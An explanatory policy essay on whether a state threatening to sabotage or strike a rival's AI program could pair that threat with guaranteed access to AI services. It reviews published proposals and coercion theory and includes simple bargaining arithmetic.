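# Guaranteed AI benefits for a state whose AI program is being coerced

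## What does it mean to pair coercion of an AI program with guaranteed benefits?

Some scholars expect states to threaten, sabotage or even bomb a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program to slow it. The coercing state could pair such a threat with a benefit guarantee, which is a promise to give the rival a lasting supply of AI services, models, computing power or the money that AI earns if it accepts limits on the AI it builds. The promise is meant to persuade the rival that the coercing state wants to stop a dangerous project, not to keep the rival poor. Nuclear diplomacy offers precedents, since governments have traded civilian nuclear technology for restraint over weapons since the 1950s, but benefit guarantees for AI have so far only been proposed.

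### Why a state might attack a rival's AI program

The best-known argument that states will coerce rivals' AI programs comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, well ahead of the rest. If that state keeps control of the system, it might escape nuclear deterrence by using it to find every hidden missile submarine or to build defences that no retaliation could get through. If it loses control, everybody is in danger. Rivals come off badly either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, though the likeness is loose because nuclear deterrence rests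 on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM rests on pre-emption.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the available means as a ladder. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a system during its training so that it performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Next come open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, then missile or bomb strikes on the data centres themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary. At the top, a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a grimmer list that includes assassinating researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across a continent, though he expects the likelihood to fall steeply as the measures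 get worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the missile threat is left, which would be dangerously unstable.

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March 2026, probably the first deliberate air strikes on such sites. An Iranian news agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was related to its support for enemy military and intelligence work. Nobody claimed that the strikes were meant to slow an AI program, so they show that data centres can be attacked but are little evidence that a state would attack them for that purpose. The strikes also knocked out banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. A state that wants to hit only a rival's most dangerous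 computing may therefore also disrupt shops and banks that depend on the same data centres.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. The first is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent). The second is that, if so, China will act, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that, if both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and the claims may not be as independent as the multiplication assumes, but a chance of that size is reason enough to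 ask what might make such a confrontation less bitter.

### Why a limited strike can look like an attempt to keep the target poor

A country that loses a uranium enrichment plant loses a route to the bomb and perhaps some reactor fuel, but most of its economy carries on as before. It is harder to stop an AI program without harming the rest of the economy, because the skills that would help a system design weapons also help it design medicines, run factories and write software. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect AI to change the basis of economic power. Large numbers of capable AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would do the work of a skilled workforce, and a nation's strength would come to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

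A government that accepts this forecast has to take a demand to stop very seriously. Even if the demand concerns only one training run in one building, that run was going to produce the country's next workforce as well as its next arsenal, and according to the same forecast, a rival who forbids it will grow richer in the meantime. The coercer may care only about weapons or about losing control, but the target cannot easily tell that motive from a plan for permanent economic superiority, because both would lead to the same strike.

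Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They want rivals to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, with the help of inspections, so that attacks spare data centres that only run everyday consumer services. This would reduce the damage, but it would protect only the AI that a country already uses. It would not replace the better AI that the country would have built next. According to the forecast that makes AI worth fighting over, most future wealth will come from that better AI.

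### Threats, assurances and inducements

*Coercion* here means using threats or limited harm to make another state choose to change its behaviour. The state that makes the threat is the *coercer*, and the state whose program is at stake is the *target*. The term does not imply that the coercer is in the wrong, since a state can coerce in self-defence. MAIM's critics and defenders have argued about this. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression.

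The definition covers only threats that the target knows about, so it excludes the secret sabotage that MAIM includes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that because training runs are unpredictable, a sabotaged run can pass for bad luck. But a target that blames its own engineers doesn't know that anyone is demanding anything. Secret sabotage may therefore delay a program, but it can't persuade a government to give one up. It also can't be paired with a promise of benefits, because the saboteur would have to admit to the sabotage to make the offer.

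Two kinds of promise can accompany such a threat. An *assurance* is a promise that the threatened harm will not follow if the target complies. An *inducement* is a benefit promised in return for compliance, beyond the absence of harm, such as a share in the gains. A *benefit guarantee* is an inducement that is a standing commitment rather than a single payment.

A promise of survival is easily confused with a promise of prosperity, and the difference matters. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that adversaries who perceive an American bid for dominance might attack to prevent it, even if dominance is technically out of reach. They want a credible commitment, meaning a pledge about future action that adversaries believe the United States will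 keep. This pledge is very ambitious, but even if everybody believed it, it would not cover prosperity, since a country can keep its government and its borders, never suffer an attack, and still fall further behind every year.

An objection to MAIM shows why a state might need an inducement as well as an assurance. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that halts its AI program loses essentially as much as a state whose program is attacked, since each ends up without the program. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a determined rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. That seems right, but it shows how threats can slow a state that defies them, and the state still has little reason to comply.

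Some simple arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Let *V* be what the program is worth to the target if it succeeds, and *p* the chance that the coercer disables it. If an attack costs the target nothing beyond the program, defiance is worth (1 − *p*)*V* and compliance is worth zero. The target does better by defying even when *p* is 0.9. The coercer can respond by adding further harm, *H*, to the attack, which means going up the ladder. Or it can offer a benefit worth *G* for compliance. If the target thinks the benefit will really arrive with probability *q*, it should comply when

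*qG* > (1 − *p*)*V* − *pH*.

Suppose the program is worth 100, an attack would succeed with probability 0.8, and there is no further harm. Defiance is then worth 20. A benefit worth 50 makes complying the better choice if the target thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving (an expected value of 25), but not if the target thinks the chance is 30% (15). The assurance also matters, because a target that expects to be attacked after complying must subtract that damage from the value of complying. Real governments do not reckon like this, and the calculation leaves out pride, domestic politics and fear of what the coercer will do with its lead. Still, it shows that even with a perfect assurance, a target that complies loses its program, and only the inducement can make up for that loss.

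### What there is to share

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's help. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at any given time.

Training a frontier model occupies a very large cluster of specialised chips, often for months. Running the finished model takes far less computing power per task, but the tasks are continuous, and a country that wants AI to do the work of millions of people will need a great many chips. The same chips can often do both jobs, so a limit on training need not deprive a country of its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe low-level software that would let a chip run models freely but require permission before the chip switched to training or joined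 a larger cluster. They propose this mainly to keep smuggled chips from dangerous actors, though a similar mechanism could help enforce an agreed limit on training.

A country that stops training its own frontier models could use someone else's in two ways. With *hosted access*, the model runs on the provider's computers and users reach it over a network, so the provider can watch, limit or end the use. Alternatively, the provider can hand over the model's weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes much the same choice for a group of American allies, who could let users connect directly to the shared model or pass the model to a licensed body in each member state. Among allies the choice is partly about speed and efficiency, but between a coercer and its target it is about power, because the coercer can cut off hosted access, while weights are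 very hard to get back once handed over.

### State A and state B

The rest of the discussion uses one imaginary case.

Suppose state A has the most capable AI models in the world, and state B is not far behind. A demands that B train no model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If B goes over the limit, A will disable B's data centres by cyberattack, or with missiles if a cyberattack isn't enough. A also guarantees that B's citizens, companies and public services can use A's models for as long as B keeps to the limit.

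Either the United States or China could be A. Delaney treats the United States as the leader but notes that the same logic applies with the roles swapped. A similar demand to A's appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition that would forbid more capable general models, permit safe and narrow ones, and pressure states outside the agreement, starting with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions.

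This case differs from the usual picture of MAIM because the state making the threat, A, is ahead in AI. In Delaney's version the threat comes from the state that is behind, which has few AI benefits to offer a leader. A can offer a valuable guarantee of access because it has models worth having, but its lead also makes the offer suspect, since A stands to gain most if B stops. The case leaves open whether A limits its own training. Delaney thinks a state frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself, and that the other side would then be more willing to settle.

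No state is publicly known to have made a rival an offer like A's, and reports of the American and Chinese talks in the autumn of 2026 describe nothing close to it, though a secret offer would not appear in them. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They planned to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The same week Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese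 customers rent computing power (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), with no sign of a guarantee in return for restraint.

The evidence on whether A's offer could work is therefore indirect. It comes from coercion theory, from China's response to American chips, and from nuclear bargains such as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

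Before accepting, B's leaders would have to judge whether A's promises are credible and how dependent on A their country would become. A would have to keep supplying its models after B stopped building rivals to them, and refrain from attacking. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls part of this credibility problem the assurance dilemma, because steps that make a threat more believable can make the matching assurance less believable. Even if A kept its word for ten years, B's hospitals, banks and ministries might by then run on A's models, and the engineers who could have built B's own might have retired or left. A could then coerce B without missiles, by threatening to switch the models off.

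## Who has proposed trading AI benefits for restraint, and on what terms?

Company executives, researchers and commentators have proposed such trades. Most of their proposals would do little for state B, because they offer AI to allies, to poorer countries, or to a rival that has already lost the race. Only a few would give anything to a rival that is still competing.

### Offers that reach the rival last

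Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this trade in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its own chip supply, building fast, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI for military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot would be sharing the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. He thought this was a bit like Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the key passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to attack it.

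Under this plan, the coalition's worst adversaries would be the last to accept. Amodei expected the coalition's growth to isolate them until they were better off taking the same terms as everybody else. They would give up competing with the democracies in exchange for receiving all the benefits and not having to fight a stronger enemy.

China's leaders would find these terms hard to accept, because they require much more than halting a dangerous project. Countries that join have to help promote democracy, and Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up. A one-party government would probably conclude that the coalition wanted it out of power, even if the offer included generous AI services.

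Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar proposal a few months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The United States and its closest allies would build superintelligence together. They would offer a wider group of countries, including some non-democracies, a share in its peaceful uses and a promise not to use it against them. In exchange, those countries would forgo their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Aschenbrenner would make China an offer only once the United States was clearly going to win decisively. China would get a share in the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. If it refused, it would face an American superintelligence without any deal.

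Aschenbrenner's proposal is the closest of those from 2024 to A's offer to B. It combines an assurance with an inducement and leaves China's form of government alone. He proposed it partly because a desperate China might otherwise try to sabotage the Western project. But the offer would be hard to time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait for American terms. If they are right, an offer made when the United States has nearly won would come too late to prevent an attack. If Washington made the offer earlier, China might still think it could keep up, and would then want much better terms.

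By January 2026 Amodei was emphasising pressure over benefits. *The Adolescence of Technology* lists five defences against the use of AI to seize power, including refusing to sell chips to China and supplying AI to democracies so that they can outmatch autocracies militarily. None of the five offers a rival benefits in exchange for stopping. Amodei cannot see how anyone would convince authoritarian states to stop, given how valuable the technology is and how hard an agreement would be to enforce, though he sees some chance of cooperation against biological weapons. In his view, withholding chips would slow those states for a few years, which democracies could use to build their own systems more carefully. He also raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists.

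### Offers to allies and poorer countries

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, drew on the same nuclear precedent in *Chips for Peace* (2024). He proposed that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Sharing the benefits would help compensate for the burden of regulation. Members would also stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement, for example by using export controls to deny them advanced chips and cloud computing. This is a serious penalty because the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain, but it is much milder than an attack on a data centre.

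A country with no frontier program gives up very little by joining such a group, and it may gain hospitals and schools that use excellent AI. State B would have to give up models nearly as good as A's. The same benefits could therefore be worth accepting for a small country but not for B. O'Keefe designed his package with small countries in mind.

Clare, Manning and Dennis come closer to B's problem in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, where they ask why anyone would share AI at all. Summarising a report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, they find that some advocates want faster growth in poor countries, while others want more countries to be able to build their own AI. Leading states may have geopolitical reasons, such as winning partners and keeping a rival's technology out of new markets, or making access conditional on safety standards. They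 may also want to make "losing" the AI race look less harmful, so that competitors take fewer risks.

That last motive is also the reason for a benefit guarantee, but Clare and colleagues do not pair it with a threat. They discuss sharing that a leading state might offer competitors in general, and a government that has just lost a data centre to sabotage would be much harder to persuade. The motives can also conflict. Clare and colleagues warn that some arrangements would make recipients dependent, and that a leading state with geopolitical aims might see this as an advantage. If A designed its guarantee to gain that advantage, B would be right to be suspicious.

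### Offers to a rival that is still in the race

The United States could also trade directly with China, without a coalition. For instance, it might supply specialised AI for defence if China credibly stopped its riskiest projects and refrained from stealing American model weights. If China refused, it would not receive the AI, and the race would continue.

A government that gave up its whole frontier program would probably want more than this. *Benefit-sharing* gives a country gains that leave relative power roughly unchanged, such as money or supervised use of a model. *Power-sharing* gives it gains or control that shift the balance, such as the model weights or a veto over how the leader uses its best systems. A small ally may settle for benefits, but China has reason to hold out for power, since otherwise the United States could break the agreement, keep the technology, and leave China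 with little in return for its restraint. Offering any reward for stopping could also lead a state to speed up its program first so that it has more to bargain with.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the rival's reward can come from the agreement itself. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he imagines two powers that can each seek either domination or a stable defence, meaning AI-designed defences and inspections so good that neither side could conquer the other. In his rough payoffs, each gets 95 if both choose defence. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each faces a gamble between 100 and −100.

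These numbers leave some temptation to cheat. A state that is sure its rival has settled for defence can gain five more points by grabbing for domination, provided that the attempt works. Suppose that it works with probability *s* and that failure costs 100. The attempt is then worth making when

100*s* − 100(1 − *s*) > 95,

which means that *s* has to be above 97.5 percent. Few governments would ever be that confident. But much depends on the figure of 95, which Drexler bases on the expectation that AI will make both sides enormously rich. If B expected only 50 from the peace, because A was going to keep most of the gains, a 75 percent chance of success would be enough to tempt it. Drexler concedes that his figures may also undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or winning back territory.

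Either power could press the other towards this agreement. Drexler would have them rely mainly on warnings about what an arms race will bring anyway, though he does not rule out ordinary threats. If B understood that a stable defence was possible and still refused, A would take this as a sign of hostile intent and step up its military preparations. Drexler considers this a natural response rather than a punishment, but B might still see it as punishment. Under his plan, B would have to accept only terms that A would also accept, and B would keep its own AI, so it would not have to trust A to keep supplying anything. The main doubt is whether the defences are technically possible, since they do not exist yet and his argument that they could relies on what far more advanced AI could design.

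The most detailed recent proposal also puts both rivals under limits. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the terms. Washington proposes the agreement, and the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies in both countries can keep training models up to a ceiling that rises at the same rate for everyone, and anyone in the world can use the results. *AI 2040* argues that China would plausibly agree, partly because it shares American worries about AI and partly because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie.

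Under this plan, each country could destroy the other's computing power if it was willing to lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half a deal, since the plan has no real procedures for making joint decisions. This is a serious gap for a country worried about its prosperity, because whoever decides how fast the ceiling rises also decides how fast that country's AI may improve.

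*Introducing Plan A* includes a calculation that is relevant to every offer of this kind. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, China's would be roughly a thousand times bigger after ten years, but America's would have grown about nine times as much, and America could easily crush China. A benefit guarantee could therefore make a country very rich and still leave it in danger. The scenario deals with this by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

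Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future AI wealth. *Introducing Plan A* calls this a nice gesture rather than a necessity, since no other country could do much with AI on its own. A country that refused would presumably get no new chips, because chip factories would sell only to licensed customers. China gets equality because it is strong enough to refuse, while the deal for these weaker countries is more like the benefit guarantee that A offers to B.

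### What a deterred state gets under MAIM

MAIM offers a deterred state very little apart from mutual restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and keeping their own country competitive, and none of these three policies is an offer to the rival. Replying to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence may push reluctant states into "stabilizing win-win arrangements", which they describe as inspections, verification and agreements that both sides can enforce. The rival would be safer because its opponent was under the same limits, but they name no services, models or money that it would receive.

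One of Hendrycks and Khoja's own worries suggests that this is a mistake. They think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it could no longer hope to disrupt the leaders' projects or steal their best models. Guaranteed access would give such a country another way to get good models. That would remove part of its reason to fight, but not all of it, since they also expect that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

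### Dropping the threat, or the race

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, proposes replacing the threat with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also limit its use of new AI capabilities to avoid seeming intent on subjugating other countries, and the two governments could work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough because the two governments trust each other so little. He therefore wants the United States to watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and make its data centres and infrastructure so resilient that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed.

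Mazarr's plan doesn't require anyone to stop building AI, so it doesn't need to offer benefits in exchange for restraint. If China refused, it would lose only the American promise. The plan makes most sense if superintelligence arrives as he expects, in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could take control. In that case, much of the case for coercion disappears, and so does the need for a benefit guarantee to soften it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect faster change. They say most projections put superintelligence only months to years away once AI systems do AI research by themselves. If change comes that fast, a frightened government might well break a promise not to attack.

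Mazarr also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. They think putting AI to use across the economy matters as much as having the best model. This is a problem for the offers Amodei and Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024, which would appeal to China only if it believed it was losing.

Tegmark objects to the race itself. He argues that if the democracies try to win it, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. They would be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He believes we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up better off than the loser, but he says both sides would lose massively in this one, whichever finished first.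 If so, the benefits Amodei wanted to share would never arrive, because nobody would control the system meant to produce them. Amodei also takes loss of control seriously, but he thinks careful builders can probably avoid it, and he is very worried about an authoritarian state getting there first. Their disagreement is largely about how likely each of these disasters is.

Tegmark would have each country develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals. National regulators would set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and would keep AGI off the market until its makers could show with numbers that it was safe. He expects governments to do this out of self-interest, so neither the United States nor China would have to compensate the other for holding back, and each would keep the gains from its own tools. Once both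 had adopted such standards, he would have them jointly coerce all other countries into following. He promises smaller countries no particular share of the gains, although he expects the whole world to become much richer.

Tegmark's plan depends on the claim that, for now, AGI would add little to what tool AI will be able to deliver, which was easier to believe in 2024. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. The models that do such work are general, and it is not obvious whether regulators would count them as tools. If they did not, a country that kept to Tegmark's limits would give up a very large amount of skilled labour, and its government would want to know what it was getting in return.

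## When do threats and promises work together?

A threat works only if the target expects to be better off giving in. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in 1966 with a gunman who says he will shoot if you take one more step. His threat can stop you only because you assume he won't shoot if you stand still. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, complain that later scholars took up Schelling's ideas about threats but largely neglected this point.

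Schelling thought the problem was worse when the gunman wants you to move back a mile, because without a long record of keeping his word, he will struggle to convince you that he won't then demand a second mile. State A's demand on state B is of this sort, because B already has a large AI program and would have to abandon work in progress. A might even have an honest reason to demand more later, which B could not easily distinguish from greed. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit that looks safe today may look too high in three years.

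Strong states often fail at coercion. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites three counts of American threats, with success rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent. A wider count found that states with bigger military budgets than their targets succeeded only 36 percent of the time when they tried to make the target change course. These figures depend heavily on what counts as success. They also leave out governments that gave in at a quiet hint, so they may make coercion look less effective than it is. Still, they suggest that a threat needs more than strength behind it to work.

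### The assurance dilemma

Pauly's explanation is the assurance dilemma, the trade-off between believable threats and believable assurances. He set it out in a 2024 article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, and developed it in the book. Suppose A moves bombers within range of B's data centres, persuades its allies to join in, and gets its parliament to authorise strikes. B will take the threat more seriously, but it will also notice that A can now strike whenever it likes, that the allies have demands of their own, and that A's parliament may not let its leader call the bombers off.

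In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly describes an extreme criminal example of a threat without an assurance, the WannaCry attack of 2017. Hackers linked to North Korea attacked 230,000 computers, locking users' files and demanding $300 to $600 to release them. Victims could not doubt the threat, since their files were already locked, but they had little reason to think that paying would get them back. After a week, only about 300 had paid.

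A target must also consider that the coercer may be lying. A government that has already decided to attack may negotiate to look reasonable or to keep its preparations secret, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept talking to the United States after choosing war. Pauly focuses more on coercers that mean what they say but end up punishing anyway. He gives three reasons why targets fear this, with a remedy for each.

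One reason a state may doubt that giving in will bring relief is that coercers usually want several things at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's government was under pressure over both apartheid and its nuclear program. It concluded that giving way on the nuclear program would not end the sanctions, and it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pauly suggests tying each demand to its own punishment, so that meeting a demand ends the punishment for it. If A also wants B to stop stealing software and to leave a disputed island, it should make clear that strikes on data centres are tied only to the training limit, and use other penalties for the other demands.

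Targets also worry that if they satisfy one coercer, another will hurt them anyway. In 1757 a British garrison in North America surrendered to a French general on agreed terms. The general's Native allies, whose only pay was plunder, thought he had cheated them and attacked the retreating column. Pauly advises coercers to show that they control anyone who could wreck the deal, by winning them over, compensating them or shutting them out. A would have to do this with allies that have their own cyber forces and at home, since a leader may promise relief that only the legislature can grant.

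The last reason is that a concession can reveal secrets. In the 1990s Iraq admitted only the past weapons work it thought its opponents already knew about, because it feared that admitting more would bring new punishment. This fear would be acute in an AI dispute, because to prove it was keeping to the limit, B would have to tell A where its data centres were and how far its engineers had got. The locations would help A plan an attack, and the engineers' progress might frighten A into launching one. Pauly suggests that the coercer show the target how much it already knows, as American and British officials did with Libya in 2003, so that the target gives away less by confessing. A might hesitate to do this, because B could use what it learned to find A's spies.

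### Testing the dilemma on 1,028 Americans

It is hard to tell from history alone whether strength undermines assurances, because strong states differ from weak ones in many other ways. Cebul and colleagues therefore registered their hypotheses and ran a survey experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each person read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025 and answered as a policy adviser.

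In the story, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Experts in the story took this to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

The researchers varied two facts at random. The first was whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. The second was whether China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam, which settled a similar dispute by dividing a chain of islands, or had since pressed Vietnam for more. People then rated on five-point scales how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused its demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. Finally, they chose one of four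 responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.40 points and lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18 points. Having kept to the Vietnam deal raised belief in China's assurance by 0.34 points and had no detectable effect on belief in its threat. People were less willing to resist when China was stronger (by 0.18 points on the four-point scale) and when it had kept to the deal (by 0.29 points). Cebul and colleagues estimate that keeping to the deal made people about 13 percent less willing to resist.

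The dilemma therefore appeared, but China still did better by being strong, because its threat gained more credibility than its assurance lost. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only about as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for the threat to become more credible. A coercer whose threats everybody already believes would gain little by looking stronger and could lose more. A might well be in that position if it had a clear lead in both AI and weapons. A reputation for restraint helps without making assurances less credible, but a state cannot acquire one in the middle of a crisis.

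These effects are small. Neither fact alone explained even 2 percent of the variation in how firmly people wanted to resist. The respondents were also ordinary citizens, who do not make such decisions. Cebul and colleagues reply that leaders tend to think further ahead than the public and so should pay more attention to what happens after a concession. The results were similar among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. This is a good argument about the direction of the effects but weaker about their size. People answering a questionnaire risk nothing, and citizens of a superpower may find it hard to imagine being at another country's mercy. The experiment also tested only assurances, since China offered the United States nothing except restraint.

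Real disputes show a similar pattern. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, analysed more than 200 coercive threats and found that states give in more readily when they do not expect further challenges. Cebul and colleagues summarise his results as showing that targets are more likely to resist a coercer that is close by, has attacked them before, or can project its power. Sechser's data cannot prove that fear of new demands is the reason, but the experiment makes that explanation more plausible.

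### Can a payment overcome the fear of further demands?

Scholars disagree about what a resisting target fears, and the answer affects how much a benefit can achieve. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a state that appeases an aggressor damages its reputation by looking easy to push around. A coercer can make up for this by demanding less or adding a side payment, but he thinks strong coercers often fail because they misjudge how large this damage is. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the target resists because it expects more demands whatever it does and so sees no point in giving up what it has, not because it wants to look tough.

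If Sechser is right, A can pay B for the damage to B's reputation, but if Cebul and colleagues are right, a payment helps much less, because B will suspect A means to take it back later along with everything else. Pauly also doubts side payments and says bribes do not address the sources of suspicion. His favourite evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove its missiles from Turkey. Research in Russian archives suggests that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to settle for the promise not to invade alone.

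But Khrushchev was giving up missiles he had only just delivered, and the Soviet economy did not depend on them. B expects its economy to depend on the program it would be giving up, so even an assurance that B fully believed might not be enough.

A made-up example shows how the parts fit together. It refines the earlier arithmetic, which assumed a perfect assurance, and the letters *p* and *q* have new meanings here. Let *p* be the chance of a strike if B defies A, *q* the chance of a strike if B complies, and *C* what a strike would cost B, including damage to the program. *L* is B's loss from giving up the program, *G* is the promised benefit, and *r* is the chance that A delivers it. All the chances are B's own estimates. If B defies, it expects to lose *pC*. If it complies, it loses *L*, expects to lose another *qC*, and expects to gain *rG*. It should therefore comply when

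*rG* + (*p* − *q*)*C* ≥ *L*.

Suppose that a strike would cost B 60 and that giving up the program would cost it 50.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*)*C* | *r* | *G* | Total | Does B comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 42 | – | 0 | 42 | No |
| Threat and modest benefit | 0.8 | 0.1 | 42 | 0.5 | 20 | 52 | Yes |
| Same offer, weaker assurance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24 | 0.5 | 20 | 34 | No |
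| Weaker assurance, larger benefit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24 | 0.5 | 52 | 50 | Just |
| Weaker assurance, doubtful delivery | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24 | 0.2 | 130 | 50 | Just |

The pressure on B depends on the gap between *p* and *q*, so *p* alone is a poor measure of it. Suppose A's military preparations raise *p* from 0.8 to 0.95 but also raise *q* from 0.1 to 0.4. B is now more certain that A will strike if B defies it, yet the pressure on B to comply has dropped from 42 to 33. The formula is also consistent with Pauly's view that targets accept a greater risk of being punished despite complying when the punishment is severe, but always need some assurance. A larger *C* can compensate for a narrow gap, but if there is no gap, B has no reason to comply, however severe the strike would be.

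A would find it difficult in practice to overcome B's distrust by offering more, despite what the table might suggest, because B has to estimate both *q* and *r* by judging the same government. If B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A will bomb it after it complies, B is unlikely to believe that A will supply it with excellent AI for the next twenty years. Distrust makes B demand a larger benefit and also doubt any benefit that A promises. A benefit guarantee is therefore most useful when B already partly believes the assurance and the remaining shortfall is small.

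The offer may also reduce the distrust. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025), Pauly is more favourable to inducements than in the book. He says offering one can persuade a target that punishment is not inevitable, especially if the offer hurts the coercer at home. He thinks this happened in 2013, when the United States offered to let Iran keep a limited capacity to enrich uranium. If A's offer lowered *q* from 0.4 to 0.25 in the example with the weaker assurance, it would add 9 to the total, nearly as much as the 10 that B expects from the benefit itself. A coercer that wanted B to stay poor would have little reason to make an offer that hurt itself and made B richer, so B could learn something about A's motives from such an offer.

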